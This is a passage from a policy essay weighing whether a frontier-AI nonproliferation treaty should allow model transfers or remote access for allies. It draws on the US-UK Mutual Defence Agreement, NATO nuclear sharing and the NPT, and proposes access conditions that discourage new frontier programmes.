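The main argument for exceptions is that an ally with reliable access has less reason to build its own frontier models. Britain's reaction to the order of June 2026 fits this, since a group of companies soon announced plans for a sovereign model. Denial may also send customers to a rival. Stratfor warned that American limits on releases and exports could help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad. Exceptions can also persuade states to join a treaty, as Scher and colleagues argue about their own draft, in which only parties may own large numbers of AI chips.

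The MDA is weak evidence for this argument, because Britain had already tested a hydrogen bomb when the agreement began, and American help has made it cheaper for Britain to remain a nuclear power. NATO's nuclear sharing is better evidence, since none of the five countries that host American bombs under it has built its own nuclear weapons. But the American promise to defend those countries, and their duties under the NPT, may explain this better than the bombs do.

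The argument against exceptions is that excluded states will see a double standard and rivals will copy it, as Russia did when it cited NATO's nuclear sharing to defend its plans for Belarus. If the United States could give frontier models to Britain, China would expect to supply its own friends, and each exception would bring another country closer to the frontier. Scher and colleagues would allow a smaller inequality, lighter inspection of sensitive sites such as military data centres, but they admit that even this could damage their agreement if other states thought it unfair.

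Excluded countries could resent transfers between favoured states more under an AI treaty than under the NPT. Most countries that joined the NPT gave up a weapon they did not have, and Article IV promised them civil nuclear energy in return. Frontier AI is useful in medicine, science and most kinds of business, so an excluded country would be giving up much more while a favoured competitor received it.

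It is hard to show that the MDA has done the NPT much damage. No state appears to have left the treaty because of transfers between nuclear-weapon states. One reason may be that Britain already had the privileges of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, so American help did not change its status.

The same would probably be true of an AI treaty. Exceptions for transfers between permitted states would cause limited resentment but also do little to prevent new programmes, because the recipient could lawfully have one anyway. Exceptions for excluded allies might persuade a capable country such as Britain, if the treaty excluded it, not to build frontier models, but other excluded states would find these exceptions the hardest to accept.

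For an excluded ally, remote use seems the best compromise. It provides most of the benefit, leaves the weights with the supplier and could be open to any excluded state that accepted the same published conditions. But the events of June 2026 showed that a supplier can disconnect an ally overnight. That risk gives the ally a good reason to build its own model, so the treaty would have to guarantee access, or at least long notice before it is withdrawn.

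The conditions for access should also differ from those of the MDA. In 1958 the United States required an ally to have already made substantial progress towards nuclear weapons, which rewarded Britain for having built the bomb. The same condition in an AI treaty would encourage excluded states to start frontier programmes to qualify for help. It would be better to offer access to states that agreed not to start such programmes.
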